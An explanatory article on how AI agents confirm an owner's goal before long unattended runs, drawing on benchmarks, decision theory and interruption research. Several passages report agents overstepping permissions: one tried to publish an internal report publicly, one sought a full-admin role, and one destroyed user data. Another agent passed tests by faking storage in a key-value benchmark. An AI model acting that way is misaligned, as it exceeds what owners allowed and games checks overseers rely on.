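# Confirming an AI agent's goal with its owner before it works alone

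## What there is to confirm before an agent works alone

In goal confirmation, an AI agent tells its owner what outcome it thinks the owner wants, and the owner accepts or corrects that statement before the work starts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. The owner is the person the agent works for, who can say what the outcome should be.

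The goal is the outcome the owner wants. It differs from the words of the request, which may express it badly, and from the steps the agent takes to reach it. An assumption is anything the agent treats as true about the goal or its circumstances without the owner having said so. A clarifying question is a question to the owner that would settle an assumption.

A run is one stretch of agent work, from the request to the final report, and it is unattended when the owner cannot answer during it. Most agent work is still short. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)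 cited customers such as Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, whose research agents work overnight and hand in finished code changes by morning.

An office task can have the same structure. At 6 p.m. one day in early October, an owner writes to an agent, "prepare the quarterly customer report and get it to the team by morning", and then goes offline. The agent can reach the company's files, databases and email, and it has the whole night to work.

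### Why a misread goal costs more in a long run

In a chat, the owner can correct a misreading in the next message, but an agent that acts on a misreading can do more damage. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists wasted compute, money and time, unwanted side effects, and users who give up in frustration. In one of its examples, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. A traveller who was watching would have stopped the agent at the first booking, rather than coming back to a whole itinerary to cancel.

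Mistakes also spread through later work. If the agent in the office example picks the wrong set of customers at 6:10 p.m., every later total, chart and paragraph relies on that set, and correcting it at 8 a.m. means redoing most of the report. If the agent has already emailed the report, a correction does not undo what people have read. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole software projects from scratch, is based on the same idea about code. A missing requirement usually affects only the patch when an agent patches an existing program, but in a new project it can affect the architecture, public interfaces, dependencies and tests.

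Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real programming sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 90.5% of these episodes, the only consequences were extra effort for the developer and lost trust. The logs showed a resolution in 9% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91% followed explicit pushback, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues infer that continuous review by developers keeps the damage small, and that such review is unlikely to scale to background agents.

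That is an inference, since the study counted only breakdowns that a developer noticed and complained about. One of its comparisons points the same way. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks in command-line sessions, and 7.8% of the episodes that damaged a system in those sessions reached something outside the project, compared with 1.6% in sessions inside a code editor. The two kinds of session also involved different agents and tasks, so delegation may not fully explain the difference.

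Questions also become more disruptive once the work is under way. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW*, a benchmark of long tasks with details removed, that a question in a long run stops the work until the answer comes and makes the owner switch attention. In the office example, the owner could have answered the question in a few seconds at 6 p.m., but if the agent asks at 9 p.m., it gets no answer until morning.

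### What the request leaves open

A colleague who had prepared the report before could probably work from those thirteen words, but an agent new to the task lacks a lot of the information it needs. Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds, which they derived from agents' failures on 33 simulated office tasks.

| Kind of missing information | What the agent does not know | In the report request |
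|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, for whom, and what counts as done | Slides, a spreadsheet or two pages of text? For account managers or for the board? |
| Constraint | The rules, thresholds and limits that apply | Which customers count: everyone with an account, or only those who paid? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | The sales database or the billing database? |
| Context | The background knowledge that gives the words their meaning | Which team is "the team", and does it expect an email or a chat message? |

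The label "goal" in the table covers only part of the goal an owner confirms. A well-made slide deck also misses the outcome the owner wants if it is about the wrong customers or goes to the wrong team. So a gap of any of the four kinds can be a reason to check.

A detail missing from the request is not always a reason to ask. The shared folder may hold last quarter's report, with its format, data source and recipients. In a similar case from Bansal and colleagues, an agent that has to find papers by "Peter Clark", a common name, could choose the Peter Clark who works in the user's own field. Such answers are still assumptions. The recipients may have changed since last quarter, and the owner may have wanted a new report because the old one was no use.

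Tang and colleagues classified 27% of their episodes as misread intent, and they describe the typical case as a plausible reading of a vague request. In 44% of these episodes, the developer's instruction left out something consequential. One developer asked whether a page of popular memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scrolling and called it pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

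### Missing, ambiguous or contradictory

"Quarterly" is a slightly different problem because the owner did name a period, but the name has two meanings. In early October, at a company whose fiscal year starts in February, the last full calendar quarter is July to September, while the last full fiscal quarter is May to July. The agent could write a complete and accurate report on either quarter, and the two reports would share only July. Pu and colleagues call this semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings and each leads to a different but possibly complete answer. They distinguish it from underspecification, where the request lacks information the agent needs to succeed.

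For programming problems, *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) defines *R* as the stated requirements, *H* as the set of programs that meet them, and *H\** as the set of programs that do what the user intended.

- A problem is ambiguous if *H\** is a proper subset of *H*, so that some program meets every stated requirement and is still wrong.
- It is incomplete if there is a requirement *r* outside *R* such that the programs meeting both *R* and *r* are exactly those in *H\**, again a proper subset of *H*.
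- It is inconsistent if *H* is empty.

One example is a function that should return a list "with elements incremented by a number". A program that adds 1 and a program that adds 2 both fit that description. If the description says to add 1 but the worked example turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5], no program can match both the description and the example.

On these definitions every incomplete problem is also ambiguous, as Wu and colleagues note, although *LHAW* treats the two as separate categories. The distinction still affects what the agent can do next. With "quarterly", it can write down both readings and ask the owner to pick, or prepare both reports. With "which customers count", the owner may have in mind a minimum spend that no file mentions. The agent then has no short list of readings to offer, so the owner has to supply the rule.

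A contradiction is worse than either. If the owner had asked for a one-page report with a separate page for each of forty customers, no report could have followed both instructions. An agent that guesses would override one of them, whereas in the other cases it only fills in something the owner left unsaid.

Requests can also go out of date. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why software that passes its checks can still be wrong, lists four ways stated requirements can differ from what people want: omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. Change covers requirements that were adequate until the product, the regulations or the accepted trade-offs changed.

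### Confirming a goal, an action, a plan or a finished job

Owners already approve many things that agents do, and it is easy to confuse one kind of approval with another. Bansal and colleagues list "What should the agent achieve?", "What is the agent about to do?" and "Was the goal achieved?" as separate problems, and confirming the goal addresses only the first.

Approving an action gives an agent permission for a single step. In the Manual mode described in Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If the owner of the customer report had stayed until 7 p.m., they could have approved every step as the agent read the customer database, computed the totals, saved the file and emailed the sales team. Each step would have been harmless and matched its approval prompt, but the report would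 still have covered July to September instead of May to July, and nobody would have asked which months the owner wanted. Similarly, in the pagination case, a developer who wanted page numbers would have had little reason to refuse an edit to the page or to the code that feeds it.

The opposite failure happened inside Anthropic, where an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Putting the report where people could read it was a reasonable goal, but the agent had no permission to make it public. An automated check blocked the step and prompted the user to decide what to do. In another incident that Anthropic reports, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

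Confirming the goal would have prevented neither. It also would not have helped a developer in Tang and colleagues' sessions who wanted passwordless login. The agent understood that goal, but the developer reported that its changes to the login infrastructure destroyed existing user data.

Breaches of explicit constraints were the most common problem in that study, occurring in 38% of episodes, compared with 27% for misread intent. About three quarters of the breaches happened because the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. These shares are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed with human experts about causes only 72% of the time. Still, confirming the goal carefully addresses a minority of what goes wrong, and permission limits have to address much of the rest.

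Approving a plan falls somewhere between approving a goal and approving an action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user accepts the plan. A plan can expose a misread goal if the misreading affects the steps. For example, a step to book a resort shows that the agent thinks the trip is a holiday. But the plan "Query the customer database for last quarter, total the revenue by customer, write a summary, send it" reads the same whichever quarter the agent has in mind.

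One option in plan mode's approval prompt both accepts the plan and switches the session to auto mode, in which an automated check replaces routine permission prompts. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, and Anthropic recommends it for tasks where the user trusts "the general direction". If the agent has misread the goal and the owner doesn't notice at the approval prompt, the owner may get few later chances to correct it.

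At the end of the run, a completion test checks the work against a stated condition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a feature in which a second model does this. The test can be no better than the condition. A report on either quarter would meet the condition "The report is in the shared folder and the team has the email before 8 a.m."

Krentsel and colleagues describe a starker case. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test because it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on the fly and stored nothing. The requirements did not say that the store must keep the values clients give it. Few people would think to write that down, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they did not.

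*SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, scores an agent's understanding of the requirements separately from the software it builds. The agent first questions a simulated client that has the complete requirements and confirms or corrects the agent's proposed readings of them. During this phase the agent may look through the supplied materials but may not start building. It gets one score for its answers to questions about the requirements and another for how the finished software does on acceptance tests. An agent can therefore understand the client perfectly well and still score low on the tests because it built the software poorly.

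Even a careful exchange at 6 p.m. can't settle everything, because the owner may not yet know everything they want. Krentsel and colleagues argue that people can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgment, and that they refine what they want as they see what they get. In their example, someone doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one. The owner of the customer report can settle the quarter, the customers and the team in a minute, but may not know until they read the report whether it should have named the customers who left.

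## When a question is worth the owner's time

At 6 p.m. the agent could ask about the quarter, the customers, the team, the format and a dozen smaller matters. Each question takes some of the owner's time, and many of the answers would not change the report. In decision theory, the standard measure for choosing among such questions is the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves if the agent knows the answer before it acts. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

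### The rule and the quarterly report

If the owner's answer would settle the matter completely, the measure is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *s*)]

- *a* is an action open to the agent, such as writing the report on the calendar quarter or on the fiscal quarter.
- *s* is the fact the agent doesn't know, here which quarter the owner means.
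- *U*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result of action *a* is for the owner if *s* is true. In this example it is minus the number of minutes lost.
- E is the average over the possible values of *s*, weighted by the probability the agent gives to each.
- "max over *a*" picks the action with the highest value.

In the first term the agent learns *s* and then picks the best action for it, while in the second it has to pick a single action without knowing *s*. The difference is never negative, because an agent that has learned *s* can still take the action it would have chosen without knowing it. The agent should ask when EVPI is greater than the combined value of the owner's lost time and attention and any delay while the agent waits.

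Suppose a report on the wrong quarter takes 120 minutes to redo and asking a question takes 5. The agent thinks the owner probably means the calendar quarter, with a 30% chance that this is wrong. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is the calendar quarter, and the expected rework is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes. If it asks and gets a perfect answer, there is no rework. Asking therefore saves an expected 36 minutes of rework and takes only 5, so the agent should ask.

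If the chance of error is only 3%, perhaps because the last six reports all used calendar quarters, the answer would save 3.6 minutes on average (3% of the 120 minutes lost to an error). The question takes 5 minutes, so the agent should proceed and record the assumption. The break-even chance of error is 5 ÷ 120, or about 4.2%.

| Situation | Value of the answer (minutes) | Cost of asking (minutes) | Better choice |
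|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of the wrong quarter | 36 | 5 | Ask |
| 3% chance of the wrong quarter | 3.6 | 5 | Proceed and record the assumption |
| 30% chance, but the owner catches only 60% of errors | 21.6 | 5 | Ask |
| 30% chance, but the owner sleeps past the deadline | 0 | 5 | Proceed and record the assumption |
| 30% chance, but two versions cost the owner only 3 minutes | 3 | 5 | Prepare both |

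The last three rows change one part of the example at a time. In the first, the agent writes "I'll cover July to September" and the owner, who is packing up, would notice a mistake only 60% of the time. The answer is then worth 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 minutes, and the break-even chance rises to about 6.9%. This owner's approval lowers the chance of a wrong quarter from 30% to only about 15%. The calculation also assumes that the owner never "corrects" an assumption that was right. If the owner did so in 10% of the cases where the agent was right, it would waste 8.4 minutes on average, and the answer would be worth 13.2 minutes.

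If the owner sleeps past the deadline, the answer comes after the agent has sent one report or the other, so it can't help with that choice. The agent could hold the report until the owner wakes up, but then the missed deadline counts as a downside of asking. Waiting is worthwhile only if being late is less bad than losing about 31 minutes, which is the 36 minutes the answer would save minus the 5 the question takes.

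As a third option, the agent can prepare both versions. The two reports need the same queries with different dates, so the second may take the agent only a few minutes overnight. If the owner needs 3 minutes to open the right one, the expected loss without a question falls from 36 minutes to 3, and a 5-minute question is no longer worth asking. This works less well if the agent has to email both versions to the team, because twelve people would each lose 3 minutes, for a total of 36.

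Asking questions together also saves the owner time. Most of the 5 minutes may go on getting the owner's attention, so a second question in the same message might add only 1 minute. A doubt worth 3.6 minutes is therefore worth adding to a message the agent is already sending, even though it wouldn't justify a separate interruption.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a program at Microsoft that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help, and the program then chose between doing nothing, asking the user and going ahead.

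Horvitz starts with only two choices, to act or not to act. Each can turn out well or badly depending on whether the user has the goal in question, so there are four utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)

and the expected utility of not acting has the same form. If the two are plotted against *p*, each is a straight line, and they cross at a threshold *p*\*. Above it, the program does better to act.

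Asking adds a third line. An unneeded question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the action, asking first is a little worse than just doing it. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it can be the highest of the three in the middle of the range.

In a made-up example, if the user has the goal, acting is worth 1, doing nothing 0.2, and asking 0.9. If the user doesn't have the goal, acting is worth 0, doing nothing 1, and asking 0.8. Doing nothing is then best when *p*, the probability that the user has the goal, is below about 22%, asking is best between 22% and 89%, and acting is best above 89%. Without the option to ask, the program would switch from doing nothing to acting at about 56%.

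The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz's threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on another task, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a failure to help does more harm. Users of LookOut could also set the two thresholds themselves.

If the user was too busy to reply, LookOut's animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the program estimated that the user probably wanted help. When a program is unsure, Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but getting it right. For example, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day.

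When the owner has explicitly asked for a report, the agent has less reason to do nothing, so it mainly has to choose between asking and acting. If asking takes 5 minutes and a wrong guess leads to 120 minutes of rework, the agent should act once it is about 95.8% confident which quarter the owner means. It can also do only part of the work, such as preparing the tables that both quarters need, and leave the summary for later.

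Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) object in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model covers a single decision, whereas the steps of a long agent task depend on one another. A bad guess by LookOut meant a few extra clicks for its user. In a long run, the 120 minutes is an estimate of how far a mistake will spread before anyone sees it.

### What an interruption costs

The 5 minutes is hard to measure. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tested whether the moment of an interruption matters. They first showed 25 people recordings of three computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks that many people agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of a step.

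Sixteen other people then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a short film and finding a publication on the web. Each person did every task four times, with an interruption at the best moment, at the worst moment, at a random moment or not at all. The interruption was a full-screen window that showed the first paragraph of a news story and made them choose a title for it.

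Participants rated annoyance 56% higher after an interruption at the worst moment than at the best, and frustration 49% higher. They rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when interrupted at the best moment. But the timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took. The study may have missed small delays, because the log recorded events only to the nearest second.

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people play a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" interrupted them every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The questions were about human resources in one set and unrelated to it in the other, such as how many hot dogs a company party would need.

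| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails, without the interruptions (minutes) | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration (scale of 1 to 20) | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |

People answered the emails faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, though they wrote somewhat shorter messages. The number of errors didn't differ significantly. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this causes more stress and takes more effort. The measured times leave out the minutes spent on the supervisor's questions, so they don't include all the time the interruptions took. Each set lasted only about 20 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about a whole day of questions.

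In this experiment, Mark and colleagues varied the topic and medium of the interruptions, not their timing, and found no lost time on the main task. Gulati and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a measurement of how hard it is to recover from badly timed interruptions.

*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper from Sacred Heart University, reports instead that interruptions lengthened task times and had no effect on stress. In a study of instant messages, Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people interrupted early in a search task were more likely to forget what they were looking for than people interrupted late.

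None of these experiments gives a figure that applies to the owner of the customer report. Their participants had to leave one task for another, but an owner who has just sent a request is still thinking about it. Being asked "Which quarter?" at 6:01 would probably annoy them less than being asked at 7:30, during dinner.

The agent often doesn't need to know exactly how much of the owner's time a question will take. If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong, it should ask even if the question would take 30 minutes. At 3%, the estimate matters, because a 3-minute question would be worth asking and a 5-minute question would not. Mark and colleagues also found that personality test scores predicted how quickly people finished interrupted work, so one average time for all owners would be wrong for many of them.

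### Estimating what an answer is worth

The agent also has to estimate how useful the owner's answer would be. Gulati and colleagues list several recent approaches. Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked clarifying questions by their expected value of perfect information. Other researchers let a model ask when its confidence falls below a threshold, or treat each question as an experiment and look for the one whose result would be most informative. Gulati and colleagues criticize the threshold methods for treating an answer as equally useful at any point in the work, although its value falls as the work goes on.

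Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to put questions to the user on an agent's behalf. Ideally, such a model would choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average drop in uncertainty about the user's goal once the reply is in. Nobody can calculate that over every goal a user might have. During training, however, the researchers know the true goal, so they can check whether a reply made it look more likely. The reward for a question is

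*R* = [log *P*(*g* | *x*, *q*, *r*) − log *P*(*g* | *x*)] ÷ *L*

Here *g* is the text of the true goal, *x* is the conversation and the agent's actions so far, *q* is the question and *r* is the reply. *P* is the probability the model assigns to *g*, and *L* is the length of *g* in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable, and zero if the agent asks nothing. It can be negative if the reply only distracts the model.

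During training, the model writes several candidate questions for the same situation, and a simulated user answers each one. Training then makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely. The simulated user reveals a detail only if the question is specific and relevant, because otherwise the model could collect rewards with vague questions. The average reward started near zero and reached about 0.15 by step 200, which means that a typical exchange raised the probability of each token of the goal by about 16%.

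Deng and colleagues paired the trained model with five agents and tested it on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for airlines. The model had been trained only on retail tasks.

| Who asks the questions | Average success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.6% | 0 |
| An untrained model with 8 billion parameters | 23.0% | 2.6 |
| The trained model with 1.7 billion parameters | 27.3% | 1.2 |

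The untrained model asked more than twice as many questions, and the agents did slightly worse on average than with no questions. In a separate test with one of the agents, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions. The success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the agent's context and distract it. If so, a needless question does some harm even if answering it takes none of the owner's time, and the 5 minutes in the report example don't account for that harm.

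The improvement is modest, at 5.4 percentage points on the airline tasks and 1.4 on the retail tasks, or fewer than three extra tasks in each set. Results from one of the five agents give a rough idea of how much there was to gain. It completed 15.4% of tasks from vague requests, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18.0% when the researchers gave it the user's full intent from the start. The questions therefore achieved most of the gain this agent got from knowing the full intent, but it still failed more than four in five tasks for other reasons.

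Information gain also differs from the value of information. Suppose the agent is equally unsure about the quarter and the typeface of the report. Either answer removes the same amount of uncertainty. But a wrong quarter wastes 120 minutes and a wrong typeface perhaps 2, so asking about the quarter saves an expected 60 minutes and asking about the typeface saves 1. The reward in Deng and colleagues' method includes neither the harm a mistake does nor the time a question takes from the user. They write that a practical system should separately check whether the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user.

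The method has two other limits for an owner who is about to leave. The model asks its questions after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, not before the work begins. The training also needs the true goal, which real owners rarely write down in full.

### Asking when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent can redo work that used the wrong quarter, but some mistakes are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help to avoid permanent mistakes. The paper uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash.

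In their model, an agent faces *T* situations in sequence. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all *T* rounds. Even a 0.1% risk in each round leaves only about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all *T* rounds minus its own.

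The first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means the agent could be almost sure to cause a catastrophe even when a mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that asks too rarely never gets help in most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

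The second theorem is positive, but it needs several conditions:

- What the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the loss in safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor's behaviour must belong to a family of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn, by one of two standard measures called the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension.
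- If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't pick each one exactly.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero. It mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. In the report example, an agent that had only sent the report inside the company would stop to ask about an outside address on the recipient list, even if its best guess was that the address belonged there.

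An agent can still ask many questions even if the rate at which it asks them approaches zero. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. These are upper limits from a proof, so the actual numbers could be lower, but they don't guarantee that an agent in a complicated office would soon stop asking.

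*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to settings where actions permanently change the situations that follow and where the agent also has to do its job well. In general, agents must keep asking at a constant rate or risk catastrophe, but this is not true under the conditions of the positive theorems. Gulati and colleagues leave out this exception when they summarise the research.

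The model also assumes that the mentor is there in every round and answers at once, which an owner who is asleep can't do. Plaut and colleagues want high-stakes uses of AI to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that without one it may be better not to use the agent at all.

### Where the sums can go wrong

The rule in minutes depends on the agent's probabilities, which may be badly calibrated. When a well-calibrated agent gives each of 100 assumptions a 3% chance of being wrong, about 3 of them turn out to be wrong. Gulati and colleagues cite research by Kadavath and colleagues that found language models have a limited ability to assess their own uncertainty.

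Underestimating the chance of a mistake can waste more time than overestimating it. If the true chance of a wrong quarter is 30% and the agent believes it is 3%, the agent skips the question and loses 31 minutes on average. If the true chance is 3% and the agent believes it is 30%, it asks needlessly and loses 1.4 minutes. An agent that doesn't trust its own estimate should therefore lean towards asking when a mistake would waste a lot of time. It shouldn't ask about everything, though, because twenty separate questions about 3% doubts would take 100 minutes of the owner's time to save 72.

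Calibration doesn't help with a reading the agent never considered. The owner may want the last ninety days, which is neither of the two quarters. The agent's probabilities for July to September and May to July would add up to 100% even though both are wrong. The formula would also undervalue the question, because it counts only the mistakes the agent has thought of.

The 120 minutes covers only the owner's loss, and other people may lose time too. If twelve colleagues each spend 20 minutes on a report about the wrong quarter, the total loss rises to 360 minutes. The break-even chance falls to about 1.4%, so the agent should now ask about the 3% doubt that it could ignore before. Counting everyone's time doesn't determine who may take the risk, however. Owners have a weaker claim to risk the privacy of the customers in the report than to risk two hours of their own time.

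Some losses are hard to express in minutes, such as a confidential customer list in the wrong inbox. The owner can instead give the agent a threshold, as LookOut's users could, but Horvitz points out that a threshold implies a value for the loss even if nobody has stated one. An owner who wants a 5-minute question whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.1% is treating the leak as a loss of 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. If that seems far too little, the owner can lower the threshold, but the agent would then need to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000. An agent without permission to send email outside the company doesn't need to make that distinction.

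## Whether agents notice that the goal is unclear

An agent can weigh asking a question against risking 120 minutes of rework only if it has noticed that it might be wrong. If it reads "quarterly" as July to September and never thinks of the fiscal year, it won't ask which one the owner meant.

To ask well, an agent has to notice what is unclear about the goal and judge whether it can find the answer itself. The months in last quarter's report may show which quarter the owner means, but only the owner can supply a minimum spend that no file mentions. An agent with poor judgment may ask about things it could have read in the shared folder, or it may search the folder for an hour, find nothing, and send work based on a guess.

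Two benchmarks from Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, measure how well agents notice that a goal is unclear. Both start with tasks that agents can already complete, then make the requests less clear.

### Taking details out of a request

For LHAW, Pu and colleagues took tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has tasks that need several software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm's office, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs. The researchers kept tasks on which leading models did reasonably well with the complete request, so that if a model failed after details were removed, the missing details were probably the cause.

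A language model first splits each request into small pieces of information, such as a file name, a threshold or a date range. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes if the agent uses the wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value on its own. Together they give a priority score:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

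The name of the output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because a file with the wrong name fails the task and the agent can't guess the right one. An essential input file scores 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder's contents. A purely cosmetic detail scores 0.

This score is a rough version of the calculation for the quarterly report, with criticality in place of the 120 minutes of rework and the other factor in place of the 30% chance of a mistake. It leaves out the owner's time and depends on a language model's guess about what another agent can guess.

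Pu and colleagues then alter the request in one of three ways. In one spreadsheet task, the owner wants the header cells in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. The researchers can delete the colour, or replace it with vague words ("a specific shade of blue") or a generic phrase ("an appropriate color"). For the published tasks, they only deleted details, one or two from each request.

Finally, they ran agents several times on each altered request and sorted the requests by what happened:

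- A request is outcome-critical if every run fails.
- It is divergent if some runs succeed and the runs end in different states.
- It is benign if every run succeeds, because the agent reliably works out the missing detail.

Requests that had turned into a different but valid task were discarded. For example, if the ages are removed from a request to list users aged 18 to 34, an agent that lists all users has followed the request exactly as written.

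| Source of the tasks | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |
| All | 121 | 94 | 70 | 285 |

The 70 benign requests matter because without them an agent could do well by asking about everything. A good agent checks its environment and does the work on these requests without asking.

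### How much questions recovered

Five models attempted the altered requests with and without a tool for asking questions. A language model played the owner and answered from the complete request. The main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. These are the results on MCP-Atlas:

| Model | Complete request | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
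|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

All three models scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these models could solve. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 53 points when details were missing and regained 31 by asking for them. Nearly all the recovery came from the outcome-critical requests, where its success rate rose from 14% to 70%, while on the divergent ones it rose only from 73% to 77%.

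The last column is the total gain divided by the number of questions a model asked in 300 runs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions. On the twenty benign requests, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask questions. The difference is only two tasks and may be chance, but it fits Deng and colleagues' earlier finding that needless questions can distract an agent.

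The asking rates are less certain than they look. A rate of 73% would mean that Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 219 of its 300 runs, but Pu and colleagues count only 186 questions from it in total. The ranking of the models is probably right, because the researchers' separate count of runs with questions gives the same order at lower rates.

Missing constraints did more harm than missing background knowledge. Without asking questions, the models solved 31% to 37% of the MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or a time range. They solved 75% to 92% of those that lacked background knowledge, although there were only about a dozen of these. Agents may often be able to infer what a term means, but they can't infer what limits an owner wants to set. In the report request, the agent might work out who "the team" is and still not know how much a customer must have spent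 to count.

On SWE-Bench Pro, average success fell from 91% to 73% and recovered to 79%, but models differed widely in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the outcome-critical repairs, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71% with answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose only from 45% to 48%. Sonnet had worked out more of the missing details by itself than GPT-5.2 had, but it rarely asked about the rest, even though the same owner would have answered.

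In TheAgentCompany, the problem was that asking helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its runs but gained only 5.9 points, and average success across the models fell from 66% to 30% and recovered to just 37%. These tasks are hard even with a complete request, so an answer often isn't enough for the agent to succeed. Some of the questions were also bad. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in runs where the agent asked something. The agent had asked about the wrong thing in 41% of these runs and in 58% of those that failed. It had asked too little in 26% of these runs and 48% of the failed ones.

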